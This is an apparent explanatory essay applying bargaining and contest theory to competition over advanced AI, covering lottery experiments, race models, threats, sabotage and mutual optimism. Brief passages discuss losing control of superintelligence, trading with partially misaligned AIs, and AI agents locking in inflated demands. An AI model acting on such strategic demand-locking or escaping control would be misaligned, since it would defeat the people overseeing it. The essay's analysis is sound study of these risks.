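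Losers were most likely to accept the result when both players had paid to see the flip. Kimbrough and colleagues think paying was a believable sign that a player meant to respect the result. They found little evidence that choosing a procedure makes people respect it more, since losers accepted free flips at about the same rate whether or not they had asked for them. Charging for the flip still led to more fighting overall, because most pairs would not pay.

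Some pairs saved money another way, by in effect settling on a contest in which both players spent very little. In the version with the fee, five pairs never used the flip in those rounds but together earned more than 90 francs per round.

These results are better than the theory predicts, but the setting made it easy to accept a loss. The prize was a dollar, and the next flip was a minute or two away. Over 30 flips, a pair that always accepted the coin could expect to split the money about evenly. The researchers left out the last round partly because players changed their behavior near the end, although they report that other cutoffs give similar results. A single draw for permanent control of AI would also be a last round, with no earlier or later wins to offset a loss.

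### Would the stronger side agree to a fair coin?

Even if the loser had to accept the result, the stronger side might refuse to toss a fair coin. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields tested this with 180 students in *Parity Promotes Peace* (2014). Players who agreed to a coin flip had to accept its result. One player in each pair was stronger, so each franc that player spent on a fight bought a greater chance of winning. In the lopsided pairs, the stronger player should have won 80% of fights and gained 64 francs on average after spending 16, and so had reason to refuse a flip worth 50 on average. The weaker player could expect only 4 francs from fighting. In the more even pairs, the stronger player should have won 60% of fights and gained 36 francs on average, so both players should have preferred the flip.

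Pairs used the coin in 40% of the lopsided rounds and 63% of the more even ones. The theory predicts 0% and 100%, so it got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size. Refusals usually came from the stronger player. In the lopsided pairs, stronger players refused more often as the game went on.

The coin may have done better than expected in lopsided pairs partly because people fight too hard. In sessions without a coin, lopsided pairs spent about 45 francs per round fighting over a prize of 100, while the theory predicts 32. More even pairs spent about 55, while the theory predicts 48. Students also swapped roles halfway through, which may have made a fair coin easier for the stronger player to accept.

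A coin weighted to match each side's strength would have suited both players in every pair. The stronger player in this game should agree to a fair coin only if its chance of winning a fight is below about 71%. That cutoff depends on how much of the prize a fight would destroy. If fighting destroys 20% of the prize, a risk-neutral party should refuse a fair coin once its chance of winning is above 62.5%, because a 62.5% chance of winning the remaining 80% is worth half the original prize, the same as a fair coin.

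### What changes with the baseline

Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a contest that would destroy 20% of a prize worth 100. A expects 56 from fighting and B expects 24. If both are risk-neutral, A refuses a fair coin flip or an even split, because each is worth only 50 to A. B would gladly accept either.

If A is risk-averse, it can reject a fair coin toss but accept an even split. If A's utility is the square root of its share, with the whole prize again counting as 1, the contest is worth 0.7 × √0.8, or about 0.63. A fair coin toss is worth 0.50, so A would still rather fight. But an even split is worth about 0.71, so A prefers it to both. The split is even slightly better for A than a costless lottery with a 70% chance of winning, which is worth 0.70.

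An analyst who assumes the wrong alternative to a deal will therefore mispredict which deals both sides would accept. The table shows the shares for A that both would accept under three assumptions about what happens if talks fail.

| If talks fail | Both risk-neutral | Both with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Contest that A wins 70% of the time, destroying 20% | 56 to 76 | 39 to 93 |
| Costless lottery that A wins 70% of the time | 70 only | 49 to 91 |
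| Fair lottery | 50 only | 25 to 75 |

If the parties are risk-neutral, an analyst who assumes a fair lottery will propose an even split, and A will walk out. The costless lottery reflects A's strength but leaves only one acceptable deal, so it makes agreement look much more fragile than it is.

When the parties are risk-averse, assuming a fair lottery misjudges both sides and makes the weaker party, B, look much stronger than it is. The assumption implies that A might accept 30, when A would fight rather than take less than 39. It also implies that B could hold out for 25, when B would take as little as 7.

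### Rewarding power

One might object that A gets at least 56 in this example only because it would win a fight, which has nothing to do with whether its plans for AI are good. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill share part of this worry in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. They hope that groups with different values can trade their way to a very good future, but they warn that if only a few people hold power, the best moral views may have nobody to bargain for them.

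*Agenda*, a plan for making trade possible with partially misaligned AIs, gives two reasons to share with them. The first is that people might care about the AIs' welfare or about fairness, and would then share even if they had complete control. The second is that the AIs might have some power, in which case the terms depend on what each side could do without a deal. A contest baseline covers only the second reason, so it can predict that A will refuse 50 but cannot show that A deserves more than B.

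Calling a fair lottery the default would not help B, who would still get 24 if talks fail. But fairness can affect which deal they reach within the bargaining range, where B's share runs from 24 to 44. If both sides regard equality as the ideal, they might settle on 56 for A and 44 for B, the closest to an even split that A would accept. B would then get 20 more than by fighting, and A would get the same.

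A harder problem is that if stronger parties get better terms, each side has a reason to build up its strength before the talks, and what it spends is lost even if nobody ever fights. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, ran an experiment in which players divided their resources between producing things and protecting themselves, and the winner took everything if bargaining failed. Most players put too much into preparing for failure. Many of them then compromised even when fighting would have earned them more, so power did not fully determine the outcome.

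For AI developers, preparing for talks to fail largely means racing. A company or state that does not want to fight might still race to improve its bargaining position. Compromise would then save much less than it does in the model, unless the parties agreed early or agreed to limit the race.

### Rewarding threats

A party can also improve its terms by making failure worse for the other side. Suppose that A, one of the equal rivals with a range of 40 to 60, commits to doing something B hates if talks fail. A would lose 2 by carrying it out, and B would give up 20 to avoid it. A now expects 38 from failure and B expects 20, so the range for A's share becomes 38 to 80. If they split the gains from peace equally, A gets 59 instead of 50.

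If B makes the same threat in return, each expects only 18 from failure. An equal division of the savings again gives each of them 50, as it would if neither had made a threat. The bargaining range widens from 20 points to 64, but only because failure is now much worse.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such threats a serious danger to futures built on compromise. Many moral views give bad things more weight than good things. Suppose someone thinks that spending resources on causing suffering is 20 times as bad as spending the same amount on happiness is good. If 5% of all resources go to carrying out threats and the other 95% go to happiness, this person will consider the result worse than nothing. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out, because people with the best values may be the least willing to make them and could lose most of their resources to extortion. Moorhouse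 and MacAskill conclude that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires some sacrifice. They admit they have not studied the problem closely, and little about it is public, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

This objection counts strongly against relying on bargaining but only weakly against using the contest as the baseline. Even if Bob in Forethought's example held a ticket in a fair lottery, Alice could threaten to mistreat animals unless he gave it to her. Leaving her threat out of the model would not prevent it. A law against threats might, but Forethought is not sure that all the parties would agree to such a law or that it would last. Parties that are good at making threats would have a reason to oppose it.

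Some researchers would rather make threats less harmful. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggested giving an AI an extra goal that means nothing to anyone else, in the hope that people making threats will target it instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea goes back to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, have since tried to build it into agents that run on language models. In their example, Bob's agent cares about preventing people from burning money, so Alice could threaten to burn money instead of hurting animals. If she carried out the threat, no animals would suffer.

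DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the agent should care about the new goal slightly more than the real one, so that threats target the new goal instead, and should concede exactly as much as it would have before. The proposal therefore helps when threats are carried out, but when Bob gives in to extortion, he would still lose as much as he does now.

DiGiovanni's other main example is close to Powell's lottery. Two AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but commit in advance to simulate a war if talks fail and to honor the result. The simulated war has the same odds as a real one but destroys nothing. It also preserves each side's bargaining power, so it would not satisfy anyone who objects to rewarding power.

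An AI that expects failed talks to do little damage may also demand more, just as insured people sometimes take more risks. DiGiovanni suggests that parties could insist on evidence that the other side's demands would have been the same without the arrangement, but this may be hard to verify. An AI that can bind itself to honor a simulated war can probably also bind itself to other things, such as a demand. Two AIs might then each lock in a demand for 60% of the prize before either learns that the other has done so.

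### When a lottery can settle a dispute

Lotteries work well when the loser has no way to fight. Kimbrough and colleagues mention that some places settle tied elections with a coin flip, and that the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's once played rock-paper-scissors for a contract to sell $17.8 million of art. The losing auction house had no realistic way to take the contract by force.

Lotteries can also work when the parties expect many more draws. A mafia family that loses one construction contract has a reason to keep the system going, because there is always another contract. Suppose two equal rivals compete repeatedly for a prize of 100, and each fight would destroy 20% of it. A fight is worth 40 to each rival on average, so the loser of a draw gives up 40 by accepting the result. Each later draw is worth 50 on average, or 10 more than a fight, so the loser needs more than four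 of them to come out ahead. This assumes that the rivals value later prizes as much as present ones, and that they don't know which draw will be the last.

The odds in a lottery for the whole prize should also roughly match the balance of power. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that the Greek city-states used the oracle at Delphi as a kind of random device, accepting its yes-or-no answers while they were fairly evenly matched. Once a single power dominated Greece, it no longer needed the oracle for political decisions.

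If nobody can enforce the result, the parties can still draw lots for part of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and equal rivals would each expect 40 from a contest. They can toss a coin to decide who gets 59 and who gets 41. The loser still has more than it could expect from fighting, so it has no reason to start a contest. If A would win 70% of contests, A would expect 56 from fighting and B would expect 24, so they could toss for whether A gets 57 or 75. The more a contest would destroy, the more they can leave to chance. Such a draw would help rivals who agree that some deal is better than fighting but can't agree on which one.

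The same approach might work for a prize they cannot divide, such as the choice of principles that a shared AI system follows. The winner of the toss could choose the principles, while the loser gets enough money or computing power to make up for what it could have expected from a fight. If the loser values nothing else as much as that choice, no amount of either will be enough, and they will again need someone to enforce the result of the toss.

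Forethought expects that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, so groups would no longer need to trust each other. A lottery for everything might then be a realistic way to settle a dispute. But rivals still racing to build superintelligence can't count on having such contracts in time.

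## What a contest over advanced AI would destroy, and who would pay

In the worked examples, a contest destroys 20% of the prize. Nobody knows the real figure for a contest over advanced AI. It would depend on how much the rivals spent trying to win, how much safety work they skipped, and whether they turned to sabotage or war. Leaders who would escape most of these losses have less reason to settle.

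### Spending to win

Two rivals racing to build the same technology pay for much of the same work twice. Economists often analyze such races as Tullock contests, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The first coin-flip experiment included a contest of this kind. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) traces the idea to Gordon Tullock's 1967 work and to the study of rent-seeking, which means spending to capture wealth rather than create it.

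Suppose A spends x and B spends y on a prize worth V. A wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected gain is

Vx/(x + y) − x

A should keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings. Those winnings grow at the rate Vy/(x + y)², so A stops when this equals 1. An equal rival makes the same calculation and spends the same amount. Setting y equal to x gives V/(4x) = 1, so each side spends a quarter of the prize.

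If the prize is 100, each spends 25. They don't stop earlier because each could gain by spending a little more. If both were spending 10, A could spend 11 and raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 52.4%, which adds about 2.4 to its expected winnings for 1 more spent. But B can do the same, so their chances stay equal and together they use up half the prize. Each expects to come out 25 ahead, so both would prefer any split of the prize that gives A between 25 and 75.

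Total spending rises with the number of competitors. With n equal rivals, it is (n − 1)/n of the prize, or two thirds for three rivals and 80% for five. A clear difference in strength reduces spending, so the theory predicted that the lopsided pairs of students would spend less than the more even ones.

Those students spent more than the theory predicts, as people in such experiments usually do. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found that the median excess was 72%. In the contest for 100, that would mean spending 43 each, leaving each player an expected gain of 7. Possible reasons for overspending include mistakes, distorted views of the odds, and the pleasure of winning. Players stay closer to the prediction when they divide the prize in proportion to their spending than when one of them takes it all. A contest for sole control of AI is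 closer to the winner-take-all kind.

Practice doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) describes contests in which the same opponents met 20 times. One player who is confused, or who wants to win at any cost, can keep both from settling at the predicted level of spending. The other player's best reply is to spend less than the rival. If B spends 43, A does best by spending about 23.

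These figures probably overstate the waste in AI development. Money spent in the experiments buys only a chance of winning, whereas AI companies' spending also produces models that people use. The more serious losses may come from what the rivals neglect to go faster.

### Cutting corners on safety

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

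Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes the team's own AI riskier by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so each team chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1.

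The table shows the risk of disaster their formulas give when μ is 1, meaning that a team can make up for any lack of skill by dropping its precautions.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Less hostility between teams reduces the risk a great deal, and adding teams usually increases it. Knowledge can also increase the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer precautions. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on μ. If μ is 2, for example, two hostile teams that know nobody's capability take every precaution.

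A shared risk of disaster widens the bargaining range. Suppose a contest between A and B destroys 20% of the prize, as before, and haste adds a 10% chance that both lose everything. Each then expects 0.9 × 0.5 × 80, or 36, instead of 40, so A's share in a deal can range from 36 to 64. If disaster is worse for each of them than getting nothing, say a loss of 100, each expects only 26 and the range widens to between 26 and 74.

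This is true only if the deal makes disaster less likely. If AI built under the deal were just as risky, the risk would reduce the value of the deal and the contest by the same proportion, and the range would go back to 40 to 60. If the deal cut the risk to 5%, the range would be about 38 to 62. A deal that divides the benefits of AI but leaves developers rushing just as much would not avoid this loss.

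### Does a bigger disaster make rivals hold back?

A state might decide to be careful even without a deal, if it feared disaster enough. Recent models disagree about this.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equal countries that each choose to develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. It assumes that one of them will certainly build AGI and that both see the risks the same way. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the added danger.

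Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The extra 20 percentage points are worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. Suppose also that both countries lose c once either accelerates. If c is 10, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get at the normal pace. If c is 20, the problem becomes one of trust, because neither wants to accelerate first but each will if it expects the other to.

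*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states can each race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of disaster. The model assumes that pausing removes the risk from a state's own AI. A safe victory is worth 1, and C is the harm from a disaster on the same scale. The formulas also include the size of the winner's advantage, the gap between the states, and how easily luck can overturn a lead.

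In a winner-takes-all race where luck plays a small part, two evenly matched states both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, it may instead pause because its lead allows it to, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to catch up.

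Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a bigger disaster does not deter anyone once the race is under way. Two risk-neutral states are each ready to deploy an AI, and a disaster would hurt both equally. Suppose a working AI is worth 100 to the first state to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 9 and carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which each state would lose 900. The state that deploys expects 90 − 90 − 9, or −9. The state that waits while its rival deploys expects −90, so each would rather deploy at an expected loss than let its rival do it.

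If the harm from disaster doubles to 1,800, the figures become −99 and −180. Deploying first is still better by 81, because the added risk hurts both states equally and cancels out. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. With these numbers, it runs from 10 to 110 when the harm is 900, and from 10 to 210 when it is 1,800.

A state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has a 10% chance of causing disaster and its rival's has a 20% chance, its expected payoff is −9 from going first and −180 from waiting. The difference grows with the severity of the disaster. Tan sees the same reasoning in the leaders of AI companies who say they must be at the frontier because others would be less careful.

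The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In Tan's basic model, if one state waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous AI, so waiting prevents nothing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses still has some chance of winning and building a safe AI. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two cautious countries can avoid the added risk altogether. Tan's model may better fit the last days of a race, and the other two may better fit the years before that.

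A deal that actually stopped deployment would still benefit both states. In Tan's example, both would get 0 if neither deployed, which they prefer to −9 or −90. The worse the disaster, the more they would gain from such a deal, even though neither would stop alone.

### Sabotage and war

Sabotage can be wasted in the same way as extra spending. Suppose A and B each spend 25 and A halves the effect of B's spending. A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%. If B then does the same to A, each again has a 50% chance, but they have damaged both projects.

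In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a strategy modeled on nuclear deterrence. Any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its project. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope this threat would be enough to keep the peace. If it works, no state makes the attempt and little is lost.

Root (2026) is less optimistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated encounters and the possibility of a first strike, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build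 up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program, and more forceful sabotage could start a war. War is one of three dangers they see in a race. The others are that a country could lose to its rival, and that people could lose control of the AI whichever country was ahead.

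War could start even if no one set out to destroy a rival's AI. Racing states may give machines a larger role in military decisions, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system automated part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and a weaker state falling behind might want something similar. States may also fear that a rival's AI could find their submarines and mobile missiles, making a first strike possible. Fearon has argued that countermeasures would defeat such a strike, but Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear could make a government quick to launch.

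Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. People who want the United States to race say that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that other states understand this. If both claims are true, rivals have a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals had not noticed what was at stake, could not tell how far the project had got, or thought they might win themselves. If they had not noticed, the United States would not need to race. Its progress would be hard to hide because the project would need so much energy and equipment. And if rivals thought they might win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

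Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if they race. They admit that a government would still race if, for example, it saw a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China would otherwise build one, and considered both outcomes equally terrible.

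The argument is strongest against people who accept both its assumptions. A government that expects AI to spread gradually through the economy has less reason to fear a sudden defeat, and so less reason to race or attack.

### Do the losses grow with the prize?

If each side loses 10 in a war, that loss equals 20% of a prize of 50 but only 1% of a prize of 1,000. The table compares this war with a contest that destroys a fifth of the prize, whatever its size. The rivals are equal in both cases.

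| Loss | Range for A's share of a prize of 50 | Range for A's share of a prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each side | 15 to 35 (30% to 70%) | 490 to 510 (49% to 51%) |
| A fifth of the prize | 20 to 30 (40% to 60%) | 400 to 600 (40% to 60%) |

When a contest would destroy a fixed amount, settling saves as much over the large prize as over the small one. But with the large prize, the parties have to agree on almost exactly the right division, and a small error about who is stronger could outweigh everything they would save.

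In the standard Tullock contest, total spending is always half the value of the prize, so it grows as the prize does. In a model from *Success functions in large contests* (2024), where extra effort becomes more and more expensive, the share of the prize lost also rises as the prize grows, and contestants can spend more than the prize is worth. But contestants can spend only what they have or can borrow. If two rivals compete for a prize of 1,000 and can raise only 10 each, they will both spend the full 10, and their combined loss is 2% of the prize. If superintelligence is worth far more than today's whole economy, the money spent on racing to build it is close to a fixed cost.

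War could belong in either row of the table. The loss is fixed if a war kills millions of people but leaves the survivors able to build and use advanced AI. A war that ended industrial civilization would also destroy the prize.

The expected loss from losing control is the one most likely to grow in proportion to the prize. If racing adds a 10% chance that nobody gets anything, equal rivals each expect 45% of the prize from racing, so they can agree on any share for A between 45% and 55%, however large the prize is. People who believe the stakes are enormous should therefore base the case for a settlement mainly on this risk, and less on the money and equipment that a race would use up.

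Even this risk may not be enough to make a government pause alone. Roussel and colleagues use C for the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe victory. If a state comes to expect twice as much from victory but no more harm from disaster, C halves, and the state may switch from pausing to racing. They argue that governments and the public take the danger more seriously than they did in 2023, which would raise C. But hopes for AI have also risen, which lowers C.

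### A cheap victory or a useful race

One side might also hope to win before its rivals can do much damage. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning a contest that would destroy only 2% of the prize. If the prize is worth 100, A expects 88.2 from the contest and B expects 9.8. Both would accept a deal only if it gave A between 88.2 and 90.2, so they have little to gain by negotiating.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States would stay well ahead, use part of its lead to make its AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China would have to let this happen without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow it with acceptable losses.

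Katzke and Futerman add that a quick victory and a safe one may not be compatible. An AI that could overpower every other military would probably have to improve very fast, before rivals could catch up or intervene. An AI is also hardest to control when it improves fast, since methods that work on one system may fail on a far more capable one. A victory in which few people fought could therefore still carry a large risk of losing everything.

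The calculations so far have left out the benefits of competition. Rivals may develop useful technology sooner than a single cautious project would. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps also argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, accept that AGI might reduce misjudgments in a crisis and help monitor arms control agreements.

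If a contest destroys 20% of the prize, competition would have to make the prize 25% larger to leave the rivals as well off as under a deal, because 80% of 125 is 100. If the contest also carries a 10% risk of disaster, the prize would have to be about 39% larger. But under a deal, companies could still compete to make better medicines or software while agreeing not to fight for sole control of a superintelligence, so the benefits of competition are a better argument against freezing AI development than against sharing power over it.

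### Who gains and who pays

A contest can be bad for a country but attractive to its leaders. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli call this political bias. A leader is biased toward war if the leader's share of the gains from fighting is larger than their share of the costs.

Suppose countries A and B are equally likely to win a fight over a prize of 100, and fighting would cost each of them 20, as in Fearon's dollar example. Both would prefer a deal that gives A between 30 and 70 to war. Now suppose each leader gets 10% of their country's gains but bears only 2% of its costs. War is then worth 4.6 to each leader (10% of an expected 50, minus 2% of 20), the same as a deal that gives their country 46. The two leaders will therefore agree only to deals that give A between 46 and 54.

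Some deals are still possible because the leaders bear some of the war's losses. Deals may become impossible if victory gives leaders something a deal cannot, such as glory or a firmer hold on office. Suppose each leader enjoys 12% of what the country wins by fighting but only 10% of what it gets from a deal. If each country expects to win 50 by fighting, war is worth 6 to its leader, or 5.6 after subtracting 0.4 for the leader's share of the losses. Each leader then insists on a deal that gives the country at least 56, and no division of 100 satisfies both. The leaders can be rational and fully informed and still choose a war that leaves both countries worse off.

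Superintelligence could make this bias unusually strong. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people running a successful national project would gain enormous power over their own country as well as its rivals, and might be able to stage a coup. Citizens could therefore share the risks of a race and get little from winning it. But a president who expected someone else to control the AI, such as the head of a company or a security agency, would have good reason to be wary of racing.

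Elections can strengthen the bias or weaken it. Voters may punish a government that starts a costly war. But Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party facing an election every few years may prefer policies that pay off soon, even when they harm the country in the long run. Roussel and colleagues leave this out of their own model and, like Abraham and colleagues, treat each country as a single rational actor.

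AI companies have a similar problem. Suppose a company expects to make 30 by racing, with a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the public 1,000, an expected loss of 100. If bankruptcy limits the company's own loss to 50, it expects to lose only 5 from the accident and goes ahead. An accident that killed everyone would kill the company's executives too, so they couldn't escape that risk as they might a financial one. But an executive who thinks only of personal risk weighs one life against a very large reward and ignores the risk to everyone else.

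Companies can also influence how governments see the contest. According to Rendall and colleagues, the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China. They compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors may sincerely believe it. The US government has not always behaved as if it were racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

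The public seems more cautious than its leaders. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, commissioned that polling, but in a separate Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. Political bias could explain the gap between the public and its leaders, but the leaders might also have different information or fear China more.

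Political bias affects deals too. Two companies or governments could agree to share control of AI and leave everyone else with most of the risk. The bargaining range includes every deal that the negotiating parties prefer to a contest, and the public may not be one of those parties.

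## When both sides expect to win

Leaders who would bear every loss from a contest can still end up in one if they disagree about who would win. Suppose A and B each believe they have an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100. At least one of them must be wrong, but each bargains on its own estimate. Both know that a contest would destroy 20% of the prize, so each expects 0.8 × 80, or 64, from one and won't accept less in a deal. Their demands add up to 128, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

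In general, if A puts its chance of winning at pA, B puts its own at pB, and a contest destroys a fraction d of the prize, no split works when

(pA + pB)(1 − d) > 1

When d is 20%, the two estimates have to add up to more than 125% to eliminate the bargaining range. Mutual optimism begins when they add up to more than 100%, so a mild case only narrows the range. If each side puts its chances at 60%, each expects 48, and A's share can still lie anywhere from 48 to 52. The range can disappear even when only one side thinks it is the favorite. If A puts its chances at 90% and B at 40%, A expects 72 and B expects 32, which add up to 104, so no split gives both sides what they expect from a contest.

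Two sides can disagree more about who would win and still reach a deal when a contest would destroy more. The table shows how confident of winning two equally confident rivals must be before no split satisfies both.

| Share of the prize destroyed | Risk-neutral | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Above 51% | Above 71% |
| 10% | Above 56% | Above 75% |
| 20% | Above 62.5% | Above 79% |
| 50% | Impossible | Impossible |

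In the last row, both rivals could be certain of winning and still accept an even split. A shared risk of disaster makes a deal easier in the same way. If a contest destroys 20% of the prize and haste adds a 10% chance that both sides lose everything, risk-neutral rivals can still reach a deal unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than about 139%.

But optimistic leaders may also underestimate the damage. If each side puts its chances at 60% and expects a quick victory that destroys only 5% of the prize, each demands at least 57% of the prize, and no split can satisfy both. If both expected the contest to destroy 20%, each would accept 48%, which leaves room for a deal.

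### Russia and Japan in 1904

Fearon illustrates the problem with the war between Russia and Japan. In 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar and his advisers conceded almost nothing. They did not want a war in Asia, which they saw as a costly diversion from more important places. But they, like most European observers, were almost certain Russia would win, so they expected Japan to settle for less.

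When Japan's leaders met on February 4, 1904, and decided on war with Russia, their chief of staff put the chance of victory at 50%, provided the attack began immediately. If "almost certain" on the Russian side means 95%, the two sides' estimates added up to 145%, and the war would have had to destroy more than 31% of what was at stake to leave any room for a deal. Japan's estimate was modest, so one very confident side can be enough to prevent a deal if the other thinks it has a fair chance.

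The governments disagreed largely because Japan knew more. Its intelligence service knew Russia's forces in the region well, and its leaders understood how a decade of reform and training had changed their own untested army. Britain, Japan's recent ally, was the only European power with a good idea of how the army had changed. Nearly all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But Japan could not just explain its strength, because the Russians would have suspected a bluff, and a convincing explanation would have given away the plan of attack.

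### Can rational rivals disagree?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". The July crisis of 1914 seems to fit. Debs (2020) points out in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* that when Russia ordered a general mobilization that was certain to bring a European war, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated.

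Fearon notes that Blainey attributed the optimism to moods and a refusal to face facts, although scholars often treat his theory as an account of rational war. It is harder to explain how two clear-headed governments could both expect to win. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an event. Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, proved in 1976 that rational people cannot "agree to disagree". They can't hold different estimates if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The result assumes a common prior, meaning that both people would have had the same beliefs before either learned anything privately.

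If A and B are rational in this sense, they should not both keep their estimates of 80% after a frank conversation. When A hears that B is just as confident, A should wonder what B knows. Fearon concludes that rational rivals can disagree about their strength only because of private information, and that a theory of war has to explain why they don't share it.

In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) go further and argue that mutual optimism can't cause a war between rational states. They begin with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own roll. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins a point, the other loses one, and both pay a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

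A player who thinks only about the odds should play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or higher, Alice can't win with a 4, so she should decline. Bob can work out the same thing, so both decline with a 4, and then a 5 can't win either. That leaves only the 6s, but two 6s tie and the players would pay the fee for nothing, so nobody ever plays.

Fey and Ramsay think the decision to fight should unravel in the same way, because an enemy's willingness to fight is evidence that the enemy is strong. Their theorem covers disputes in which war requires both sides to stand firm and either can choose a settlement instead. If the two states have a common prior, there is no equilibrium in which they fight while both know that war is coming. The result holds even for leaders who ignore some bad news or miss what an absence of news implies. It can fail if leaders rule out something that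 is true, or if the two sides start from different beliefs for reasons other than different information.

In 2011 Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that the theorem's assumptions make peace too easy. Suppose a war over a prize of 100 is worth 25 to each side, and the only settlement on offer gives one side 80 and the other 20. Both sides know that the one offered 20 would rather fight. Under Fey and Ramsay's assumptions, its rival can still prevent the war by choosing the settlement. But a country that declines to fight, unlike someone who declines a bet, may still be attacked unless it offers its rival enough to prevent it.

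In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, one side, A, makes an offer, and the other, B, either accepts it or goes to war. Suppose B is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance, and only B knows which. If a war destroys 20% of a prize of 100, a strong B will accept no less than 56 and a weak B no less than 24. A can offer 56 and be sure of keeping 44. Or it can offer 24, which leaves it with 76 if B is weak and an expected 24 from fighting if B is strong.

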